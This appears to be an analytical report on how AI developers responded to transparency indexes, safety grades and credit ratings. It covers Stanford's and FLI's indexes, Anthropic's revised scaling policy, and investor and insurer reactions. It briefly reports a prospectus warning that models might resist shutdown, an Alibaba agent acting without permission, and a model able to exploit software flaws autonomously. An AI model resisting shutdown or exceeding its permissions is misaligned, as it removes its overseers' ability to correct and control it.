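Several of the companies later withdrew or restricted these products. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police until a national law regulated it. Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. In 2022 Microsoft said it would retire the features that guess a person's gender, age or emotions. The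 audits had helped make bias in these products a public issue, but the protests were the more direct cause of the 2020 decisions. Many critics also objected to police use of even accurate facial recognition, an objection that audits of error rates couldn't resolve.

### Three averages that don't compare like with like

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company on its flagship model. A company gets one point for each item it discloses from a list of 100, such as the wages of the workers who prepare its training data or how it enforces its rules for users. When the index appeared, one of its leaders, Rishi Bommasani, said he hoped comparing companies with their competitors would "motivate them to improve their transparency", according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

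The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The three editions differ in ways that affect the scores, so the rise and fall may not reflect equally large changes in transparency.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |
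| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | A new set of 100, with nine unchanged |

In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves and could easily have missed some, but in 2024 they asked each company to submit a report covering every indicator. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) attributes 14.2 points of the 21-point rise in the average score to information companies had never published before. Some of the remaining 7 or so points may reflect facts that were already public in 2023 but that the researchers hadn't found, and some may reflect the different mix of companies.

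The 2025 edition changed more. It has 55 new indicators and another 36 that are modified, split or merged versions of old ones (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Some indicators became stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it deliberately trained for in the later stages of development. Others became more lenient. A company that doesn't know how much energy its training used can now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know.

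Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. The researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, and these companies scored about half as much on average as those that wrote their own. This is partly because companies unwilling to write a report tend to be less open. On six indicators that any outsider can check, such as whether a company releases its model's weights, they averaged 3.5 points against 4.6 for the others. This gap is much smaller than the overall one, so the researchers probably also missed information that only the companies could have supplied.

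Most of the 17-point drop in the overall average came from companies entering or leaving the index. The average for the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 fell by about 6 points, from 55 to 49, partly because of the new indicators. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The index no longer covered the highest scorer of 2024, a partnership that included Hugging Face and had scored 85.

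### What the index got companies to disclose

The best evidence that the index influenced companies comes from the 2024 edition. All 14 companies disclosed new information, on average for 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The start-up Writer revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its first model card (a document describing a model and its limits) for Jurassic-2, which was already on the market. The index clearly prompted these disclosures, because companies made them either in their reports to the index or by updating their own documents while taking part.

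Companies told the researchers that one of the main obstacles to disclosure, especially in large companies, was getting lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to agree. Wan and colleagues say that companies developed internal processes for the 2024 index. If those processes lasted, they are a real change in how the companies work. But the researchers don't say how many companies set them up or what they involved, and they are judging the influence of their own project.

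In many of the new disclosures, companies described an existing practice without changing it. The largest number concerned the people who create or label training data, and several companies earned points by stating that they used no outside workers for this. OpenAI's score rose by one point. Its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn an inaccurate tool for detecting machine-written content and could not identify text written by GPT-4.

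Companies also tended to disclose what was easiest. In 2024, 12 of the 14 described their model's risks, but only five adequately disclosed tests for unintended harm such as bias, and four did so for deliberate misuse. Scores for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. Some companies told the researchers they feared lawsuits or wanted to protect trade secrets. Others had never collected the information or depended on a supplier for it.

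Bommasani and colleagues borrowed a test from *Actionable Auditing*, comparing companies the index had already scored with those it was scoring for the first time. The eight returning companies had improved by 19 points on average, but they were only 1 point ahead of the six newcomers, who averaged 57.5. So an earlier score seems to have made little difference, and the request for a report may explain most of the improvement.

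This comparison is weaker than the one for facial analysis. Raji and Buolamwini could test a product whether or not its maker cooperated, while the 2024 index covered only companies that had agreed to submit a report. Two companies from the 2023 edition, Cohere and Inflection, declined. Three of the six newcomers released their model's weights, compared with three of the eight returning companies, and companies that release weights usually score higher. The newcomers had also had months to read the published indicators. These factors could have hidden a real effect of the first edition.

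Interviews with companies might give a better answer. Bommasani and colleagues cite Kogen's 2022 study of the Ranking Digital Rights index, which scores technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read the index's internal documents and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies.

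The 2025 edition may also have prompted some companies to disclose more about security. By the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had made security commitments to the White House had published nothing about how they protected their model weights. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their protections, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of those disclosures. The figures cover different groups of companies, so they don't measure the improvement.

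### Disclosures that didn't last

Two of the largest falls in 2025 were Meta's, from 60 to 31, and Mistral's, from 55 to 18. They need different explanations.

Meta wrote its own report in 2025, so the researchers can't have lowered its score by overlooking something it wanted to disclose. It lost points in all three parts of the index, which cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use after release. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) points out that Meta published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. Meta had listed the kinds of harmful output it tried to prevent in Llama 2, such as help with terrorism or unqualified medical advice, but it published no similar list for Llama 4. The stricter indicators may account for some of the fall in Meta's score, but they don't explain why Meta didn't publish these documents.

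Mistral did not write a report in 2025, so some of the fall in its score may come from the change in method. Its flagship model had also changed from Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, to Medium 3, whose weights the company keeps private. Mistral lost all 15 points it had earned for information about how it built its model.

When a company stops disclosing particular facts, that is better evidence of a decline in transparency than a lower total score, because new scoring rules can't explain the missing facts. Wan and colleagues list several facts that companies stopped disclosing.

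| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 1.2 trillion tokens (units of text) of training data | Nothing on the amount |
| AI21 Labs | Computing power, energy and carbon emissions used in training | None of these |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power | Nothing on the supplier |
| OpenAI | How staff and software detect misuse, and when it suspends users | Much less, such as that the model may refuse to create an image |
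| Meta | It trained on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | The type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number of chips |

The carbon emissions figure from AI21 Labs is the clearest case of a gain that didn't last. The company first published the figure, which describes Jurassic-2, while taking part in the 2024 index. It is still public, but the company gave none for its next flagship, Jamba 1.6. A disclosure about one model soon goes out of date, so keeping an index current means persuading companies to disclose again whenever they release a new model.

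IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, the highest in the index's history, and Writer's rose from 56 to 72. Six companies have been scored in every edition since 2023.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |

AI21 Labs and Amazon, which began at the bottom, rose the most, while Meta and OpenAI fell from the top. Low ranks may have embarrassed AI21 Labs and Amazon into disclosing more, while Meta and OpenAI had less reason to worry. KLD's philanthropy ratings had a similar result, since only the companies it praised as generous changed, and they gave less.

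Regression to the mean could also produce this pattern, but luck in the scoring is unlikely to explain a 41-point rise, because two researchers scored every company separately in each edition and agreed on at least 85% of the points. A more serious problem is that the researchers searched for the information themselves in 2023, so a company whose documents were hard to find would have started with a low score and gained most from later writing its own report.

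### Why the largest developers end up in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety. Their 2025 transparency scores were between 31 and 46. Three other companies scored 66 or more, and three scored 18 or less. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large developers want to avoid an especially low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, an index can get these companies to disclose some information, but not as much as IBM does.

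Amazon's record fits this well. The company came last in 2023 with 12 points, rose to 41 in the next edition, and then stayed near that level. Meta's record fits less well, because a company worried about its rank would probably not have let its score fall by half. DeepSeek and Alibaba also scored in the middle group, with 32 and 26 points, although neither belongs to the forum or wrote a report, so a company can evidently reach that group without making much effort for the index.

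The scores could also cluster because developers find the same kinds of information easy or risky to disclose, even if none of them cares about its rank. Large developers already publish many of the documents that earn points for how people use a model, such as rules for users, but they are much more secretive about training data and computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for the resources used to build a model. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods, and Anthropic said it disclosed nothing on 27 indicators in order to protect proprietary information.

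The researchers also considered whether the forum coordinates what its members disclose, but they know of no evidence that it does. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, while Meta matched each of the other four members on fewer than 70. Meta's disclosures therefore differed considerably from the other members', even though its total score was similar. The scores alone can't establish why a company disclosed no more than it did.

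There doesn't seem to be a 2026 edition yet. Wan and colleagues published their study of the 2025 index in a journal in 2026, but it contains no new scores. When the next edition appears, changes in its training data scores will be hard to attribute to the index, because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use. The researchers designed the 2025 indicators to match the EU's template for that summary, so a company could raise its score by obeying the law.

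## What AI developers did after safety grades and downgrades

FLI has graded AI developers four times in nineteen months, so companies have had time to react to one edition before the next. They did some of what FLI asked, mostly the easier parts. The most demanding promise was to stop development if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all backed away from it, and none of their scores fell by more than 0.07 points in the edition that reported this.

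### Four editions of grades

The table gives each company's overall grade and score. The first column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
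| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Eight companies appeared in both of the last two editions. Four got a lower letter grade (OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek), Meta got a higher one, and three kept theirs. The letter grades are a poor guide to how much the scores changed. OpenAI's score fell very slightly and its letter grade dropped, while Google DeepMind lost 0.07 points and Alibaba lost 0.11, and both kept their grades.

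OpenAI's small fall combines larger changes in individual domains. Its grade for Risk Assessment fell from B to C+, and it also lost ground on governance and information sharing, but it gained on Current Harms and Existential Safety. OpenAI still overtook Anthropic in Risk Assessment, because Anthropic also fell from B to C+. Six of the eight companies got a lower grade in that domain. It is at least as likely that the panel had become stricter, or that reviewers expected more testing of more capable models, as that all six companies had tested their models less carefully. Two of the eight winter reviewers had also left by the summer.

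Most of these downgrades are only three months old, too recent to show how companies respond. Before July 2026, FLI had lowered a company's letter grade only once, when Zhipu AI went from a D to an F in July 2025. Five months later the company, by then called Z.ai, was back at a D. It had let outside evaluators publish their results uncensored and had said it would defer to external authorities in an emergency. It still hadn't published a safety framework, and in the next edition it fell to a D−.

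Z.ai's grades for Risk Assessment over the four editions were D+, F, D+ and F. The company could have responded to a bad grade and then lost interest, but the changes look more like noise than like reform and relapse every six months. DeepSeek's grade for information sharing went from F to C− to D− within a year. Five of the six original companies scored higher in the second edition, but FLI had also changed its method, cutting the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and replacing part of the panel.

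SaferAI's ratings also changed between rounds partly because its method became more detailed, according to SaferAI. In the first round, in October 2024, xAI scored 0 out of 5, and SaferAI described Meta and Mistral as "very weak" (*Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*). The second round, in July 2025, used 65 criteria. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention it, and 100% for exemplary measures, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). TIME reported that xAI rose from 0% to 18% and Meta from 14% to 22%, while Anthropic fell to 35% and Google DeepMind to 20%.

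xAI's rise was not luck, since it had no framework to score in 2024 and had at least a draft in 2025. But xAI and Meta had both promised to write frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, months before SaferAI or FLI rated anyone. They were carrying out an existing pledge, and the most a bad rating can have done is hurry them along.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has had the highest score in every edition of FLI's index. It has also revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, several times while outsiders were scoring it. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy originally set out capability levels and the safeguards each level would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable.

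Anthropic made the first major revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the revision as a "more flexible and nuanced approach" that kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. SaferAI disagreed and lowered its rating of the company. One of its staff argued that Anthropic had replaced precisely defined thresholds and safeguards with general descriptions, so outsiders would have to trust the company to handle things well.

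That lower rating probably did not discipline Anthropic, because the company removed another commitment instead of restoring some of the missing detail. In May 2025, days before it released its Claude 4 models, it dropped a promise to have protections against insider threats in place by the time it released models that capable. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told TIME that the change was "very bad process", and SaferAI cited it as one reason for Anthropic's lower score that July.

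In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to replace its loosely defined thresholds with measurable ones. Less than three months later, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. The company would now only consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. It also turned some of its commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone.

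Anthropic and its defenders have given several reasons for the change. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned much about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post defending the revision, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. A critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports the company's argument that, given the competition, sticking blindly to the old principle would not make the world safer. It adds that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, considers specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

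None of these reasons involves a safety grade. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which followed in April 2026, does devote an appendix to competitors. A rater that ranks companies against one another hopes they will compete to be safer. In Anthropic's reasoning, competition has the opposite effect, because a company sees less point in stopping if it expects its rivals to continue.

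FLI's reviewers condemned the change. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− in the same edition, and its overall score fell by only 0.01. The reviewers also found the framework more detailed than all the others. They credited its definitions and risk tiers, the appointment of an officer responsible for the policy, and outside reviews of its risk reports. Because the grading had no fixed weights, a reviewer could decide that these additions outweighed the promise Anthropic had dropped.

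That judgement is defensible. A company under pressure might have used the old pledge's escape clause, whereas an outside reviewer who reads the risk reports may find a problem. Outside review also comes close to FLI's advice in December that Anthropic involve credibly independent evaluators. But the grades gave Anthropic no reason to keep its most demanding commitment, and anyone who followed only the grades would think the policy had simply improved.

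### Meta and the approaching deadlines

Meta is the only company whose score has risen in every edition. It had no safety framework when FLI first graded it, and got an F in that domain. It published one in 2025 and a fuller version in 2026, and its grade rose to D+ and then C−.

In the new version, called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Meta commits to publishing a specification of how each of its most advanced models should behave and results on how well the model follows it. Meta also says it will assess the catastrophic risks of models it uses internally and send the authorities a summary "as appropriate". FLI's reviewers praised the analysis of how models could cause harm, but criticised its treatment of chemical and biological risks. They also objected that Meta didn't disclose its thresholds or give its board any power over releases.

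Meta may have written all this because of a bad grade, but there are other explanations. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks from Meta and four other developers to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. It also found that Meta had emphasised catastrophic risk more since its leadership changed in 2025. Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's AI work, had warned in a paper he co-wrote before joining that rogue actors could use such systems to engineer bioweapons. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic about existential risk, left in November 2025.

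The companies without frameworks help to separate these explanations. DeepSeek has received an F for safety frameworks three editions in a row, and Z.ai has never done better than a D−. Neither has published a framework, although Z.ai promised to in Seoul. China has no binding national rules that specifically address the most severe risks from advanced models. So bad grades alone did not produce a framework at either company, and the developers that expanded theirs in 2026 had legal deadlines to meet. Mistral fits this pattern less well, because it has no framework even though it operates under European law and has signed the EU's code of practice.

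Meta's response to FLI's other advice was similar. In December 2025, FLI advised Meta to complete its survey, take part in international voluntary standards efforts and sign the EU's code. Meta completed the survey, but it still declined to sign the code and has filed no report under the G7's voluntary scheme. The survey is the clearest case of Meta doing something because FLI asked, but it was the easiest of these requests to meet.

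Meta's overall grade rose in the latest edition, with its biggest gain in Information Sharing, from D− to D+. But its grade for Current Harms, which FLI bases on demonstrated outcomes, fell from D+ to D−, though two new indicators in that domain may account for part of the fall. A reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a jury finding of $375 million against it.

### xAI's fall to an F

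xAI appeared to respond to its early ratings. In July 2025 FLI advised it to bring its draft safety framework up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and SaferAI gave it the lowest score of the five companies TIME listed. xAI published a new version on 20 August, about five weeks later. The timing fits a response to the ratings, but xAI already had a draft and may have been about to finish it anyway.

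Judging by the later grades, the new document achieved little. FLI's reviewers initially welcomed its quantitative thresholds but complained that it didn't say what would happen if a model crossed one. That was still true in July 2026, when they called the thresholds "effectively non-binding" and lowered xAI's grade for the framework from D+ to D. They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

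The fall in xAI's overall score from 1.17 to 0.65 is harder to interpret because, for the first time, the company also did not answer FLI's survey. The survey matters most for Information Sharing, where xAI dropped from C to D, and for Governance and Accountability, where it dropped from D to F.

By a rough calculation, those two domains account for between about a third and five-sixths of the fall, if FLI rounds domain scores down to the nearest letter. xAI's overall score fell by 0.52, which is about 3.1 points in total across the six domains (0.52 × 6). With that rounding, a fall from C to D is a loss of 0.7 to 1.3 points and a fall from D to F is a loss of 0.3 to 1.3, so the two domains together lost between 1.0 and 2.6 points.

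The missing survey may not explain all of that, since xAI may also have become more secretive in other ways. Still, a good part of its F could reflect what xAI didn't tell reviewers, though its conduct alone was bad enough to earn a low grade. xAI already had an F for Current Harms in December, and in July reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to generate sexual images of children on a large scale.

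If xAI answers the next survey, its score will probably rise, whatever it does about Grok or its safety team.

### What became of FLI's advice

The Future of Life Institute's recommendations are a better test of its influence than its grades are, because each one is something a company could do. In July 2025 the institute listed steps that would raise companies' scores "with relatively modest effort". The table compares some of those steps with what the institute found a year later.

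| Company | FLI's advice in July 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish the full whistleblowing policy | Published |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | Publish the full whistleblowing policy | Some details shared or related policies published, but not the full policy |
| xAI | Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Not published |
| Z.ai | Publish the safety framework promised in Seoul | Not published |
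| DeepSeek | Develop and publish a safety framework | Not published |
| All companies | Publish a first concrete plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | No credible plan, according to the reviewers |

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the best candidate for an effect of the index. FLI specifically asked for it in July 2025. By that November, Anthropic had told FLI more about the policy and promised to release a public version soon, and it had done so by the following June. Others had also been pressing companies on whistleblowing, so FLI may not deserve all the credit.

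The company published a policy that already existed. Publishing it can still help employees, who can now hold the company to a public text. But FLI scored even the leading companies at or near zero on the later stages of handling a complaint, such as standards for investigating it.

FLI has had less success with advice that would limit what a company can do. In December 2025 it asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their thresholds more measurable, and seven months later it asked all three again. It also told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state laws on AI safety. In the next edition, reviewers still described both companies as sometimes hostile to safety regulation.

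### Who answers the survey

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, believes companies have begun to take the index seriously. In July 2026 he told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said more than half of the companies now answer it, after little or no interest at first, and that this "shows that they care".

| Edition | Companies that answered the survey |
|---|---|
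| December 2024 | xAI and Zhipu AI (2 of 6) |
| July 2025 | OpenAI and xAI, at least |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai (5 of 8) |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (5 of 9) |

Participation has grown since 2024, when OpenAI declined to support the project and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only referred FLI to material they had already published. But FLI has also cut the survey from 85 questions to about 35, so answering it now takes less commitment. The number of companies that responded didn't change in the latest edition, because Meta joined and xAI dropped out. In FLI's December 2025 press release, Cumming wrote that five companies had taken part "for the first time". This must mean five at once, because xAI and Z.ai had both answered in 2024.

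Tegmark runs the organisation that publishes the index, and he gave Axios no example of a decision the survey had changed. His claim is probably true in a weak sense, because someone at each company has to collect the answers and get permission to send them, which means internal discussion. The companies in Stanford's transparency index described much the same process. This does not show that any of these discussions led to a change in practice.

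He did give an example in *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), citing Google's transparency about its whistleblower policy as an improvement. Google DeepMind had described the policy in its survey answers. FLI's questions therefore led to a disclosure, but nothing in the example suggests that employees gained any protection.

Some of the answers are unflattering, which makes the survey more credible, because a company that cared only about its grade might have left those questions blank. OpenAI told FLI that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, and that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use within the company. FLI then used the second answer to recommend that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it begins. The next edition will therefore be an unusually clear test of whether OpenAI acts on FLI's advice.

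Other answers are harder to trust. Anthropic and Meta said they had implemented most of their safety frameworks, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they were still working on theirs. Meta may well be ahead of Google DeepMind on this, but FLI cannot check, and a vaguer framework is easier to implement.

### Companies that dispute the ratings

Companies have also disputed the ratings. When both raters published their second editions in July 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". That is bound to be true of any rating based mainly on public information. It is a weaker answer to Campos's complaint that Google had released Gemini 2.5 without sharing safety information, because Google could have published that information itself.

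Mistral, which came last in FLI's July 2026 safety grades, objected that the method penalises developers of open models. Mistral releases the weights of its models, so businesses can adapt them and add whatever safety controls they need. It also told Axios that it is risky to let "a handful of companies" decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One covers protection against fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove a model's safeguards. A developer can't prevent fine-tuning once anyone can download the weights. FLI has also advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights. Axios noted that the panel includes several prominent advocates of strong action on AI risk. A panel with different views might have given more credit for openness.

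Mistral scored low mostly for reasons unrelated to releasing its model weights. It hasn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, has no public whistleblowing policy, and didn't answer the survey. Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models, and both scored more than twice as high.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", and he says he doesn't believe in artificial general intelligence. FLI bases a sixth of its score on how well companies prepare for it. A bad grade can't shame a company much if its managers think the rater is measuring the wrong thing, unless their customers or staff disagree.

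### Scandals, test results and grades

FLI praised OpenAI in July 2025 as the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI had done so only after journalists revealed that the policy contained highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which limit what people may say about the company. No safety grade is as directly linked to a change at OpenAI as this press coverage is.

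The index may still have helped spread the change. FLI made OpenAI's published policy a standard and told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to match it. Anthropic did so without having had a comparable scandal. A rater may be better at persuading companies to copy an existing practice than at getting the first company to adopt a new one.

Dangerous test results have also had more visible consequences than grades, and no FLI grade is known to have delayed a release. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and considered it too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, in June, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model, citing national security.

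The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced models, but with so many conditions that neither has to do anything yet. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on terms everyone could verify. Neither company has promised to stop first, even in response to alarming capabilities.

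Developers don't reliably fix problems after incidents either. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides that they say its chatbot encouraged, and in December 2025 FLI advised the company to do more to prevent such harm and to "act less adversarially toward alleged victims". But after one of Alibaba's AI agents acted without permission, reviewers said the company had "properly addressed" the problem.

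The comparison with incidents is also somewhat biased against grades, because an incident may bring lawyers, reporters and regulators, while nobody has to answer for a grade. Managers under pressure after an incident may also fix only the fault that made the news, but a rater can ask about faults that haven't hurt anyone yet.

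## Whether investors, customers or laws attach consequences to a safety grade

Banks can tie the terms of a loan to the borrower's credit rating. In September 2026, a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion at an interest rate that depends on its rating. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026), Anthropic would pay 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate with an A rating, and 1.25 points above it with a BBB−, the lowest investment grade. The banks would also release guarantees and claims on collateral if two of the three main agencies gave the company an investment-grade rating.

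No lender, insurer or large customer seems to have publicly tied its terms to an AI safety grade, though some may have done so in private contracts. Governments have given legal force to the safety frameworks that raters grade, but not to the grades themselves.

### What depends on a credit rating

If Anthropic borrowed the full $15 billion, the half-point difference in interest would cost it $75 million a year, a small sum next to its revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The larger benefit of a good rating is access to more lenders. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* puts the market for investment-grade corporate bonds at $8.6 trillion and the American market for lower-rated junk bonds at $1.7 trillion.

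KBRA, a smaller agency than Moody's, S&P and Fitch, gave Anthropic a credit rating of BB+ in June 2026, one notch below investment grade. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026) relays the details from documents that the *Financial Times* obtained. The rating covered about $4.4 billion of junior debt in a $35 billion deal to finance chips. That debt paid about 8.5%, compared with 5.75% for the senior debt. The rating explains only part of the gap, because the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed the rest of the package.

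Safety could affect a credit rating, since a serious accident might leave a company unable to repay its debts. But investors' published worries about Anthropic are mostly financial. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reported that bankers were pressing for both companies to get investment-grade ratings quickly. By late November, bond managers expected the big agencies to give Anthropic a junk rating. The main reason, according to *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (Hindustan Times, 2026), was an amended share prospectus that disclosed about $900 billion in spending commitments.

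SpaceX, which owns xAI, obtained investment-grade ratings from all three big credit agencies around the time it went public in 2026. xAI had a safety grade of D from FLI at that point and got an F in July. The developer with FLI's best grade, by contrast, may have to borrow as a junk issuer. This comparison shows that a bad safety grade needn't keep a company out of the bond market, but it can't show what credit agencies think of AI safety, because SpaceX also earns money from rockets and satellites.

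### Share offerings and investor research

Anthropic published its prospectus in late October 2026, and 93 of the 335 pages are about risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings that models might resist being shut down or help people develop weapons. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic too. These warnings are about AI risk in general and don't depend on any rater's opinion of the company. Companies also have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one they left out.

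In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He says the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. If he is right, Anthropic doesn't seem to expect investors to reward spending on safety.

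OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a prospectus yet. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the company filed for a share offering confidentially. A confidential filing lets a company go through the regulator's review before the public sees the documents.

Investment researchers have started to assess AI developers. Sustainalytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* (2026) compares Anthropic and OpenAI on six dimensions, including safety, transparency and accountability. It draws on the government order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market and the security incident at Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents. The Fable 5 order shows why an investor might watch regulators more closely than raters, since Anthropic had the best grade in FLI's index when it lost the right to sell its newest model.

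PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance before the prospectus came out, and said the score could end up between 5.5 and 8.5. The result depended largely on whether the founders would have control and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, would keep its status. The prospectus answered part of this. According to Mowshowitz, the founders have a special share that will largely let them run the company indefinitely, and they and the employees together can overrule the trust. FLI also looks at company structure, but an investor can care who controls a company without caring how thoroughly it tests its models.

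### Insurers and customers

Insurers could charge careless developers more, but many are now trying to avoid the risk altogether. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. If a business's policy excludes generative AI whoever made it, choosing a well-graded developer doesn't improve its coverage.

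Some insurers sell AI policies, and a few of these cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, which gives the insurer a reason to compare developers. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* points out that cyber insurance went through a similar phase of exclusions before a dedicated market developed. But to set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often losses occur, and nobody seems to have tested whether developers with poor FLI or SaferAI grades cause more losses. Anthropic also told investors that the entire insurance industry might be too small to cover a catastrophic AI incident, in which case premiums would do little to discourage that risk.

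The evidence on customers is indirect. Wan and colleagues note that the three highest scorers in Stanford's 2025 transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on selling to businesses. Corporate buyers may demand more documentation than consumers do. But Amazon also focuses on businesses and scored only 39, so corporate demand can't be the whole explanation.

In the best-documented case of a government buyer reacting to a developer's safety policy, the buyer wanted fewer restrictions. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost the contract when it refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A government could instead require a minimum safety grade from its suppliers, but it would have to accept losing some that didn't meet it.

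### How the raters' criteria got into law

Wan and colleagues say that the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, from October 2023, was "incorporated into" the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. Lawmakers can adopt a rater's list of things to disclose without using its scores, and neither text attaches any consequence to a company's place in the index.

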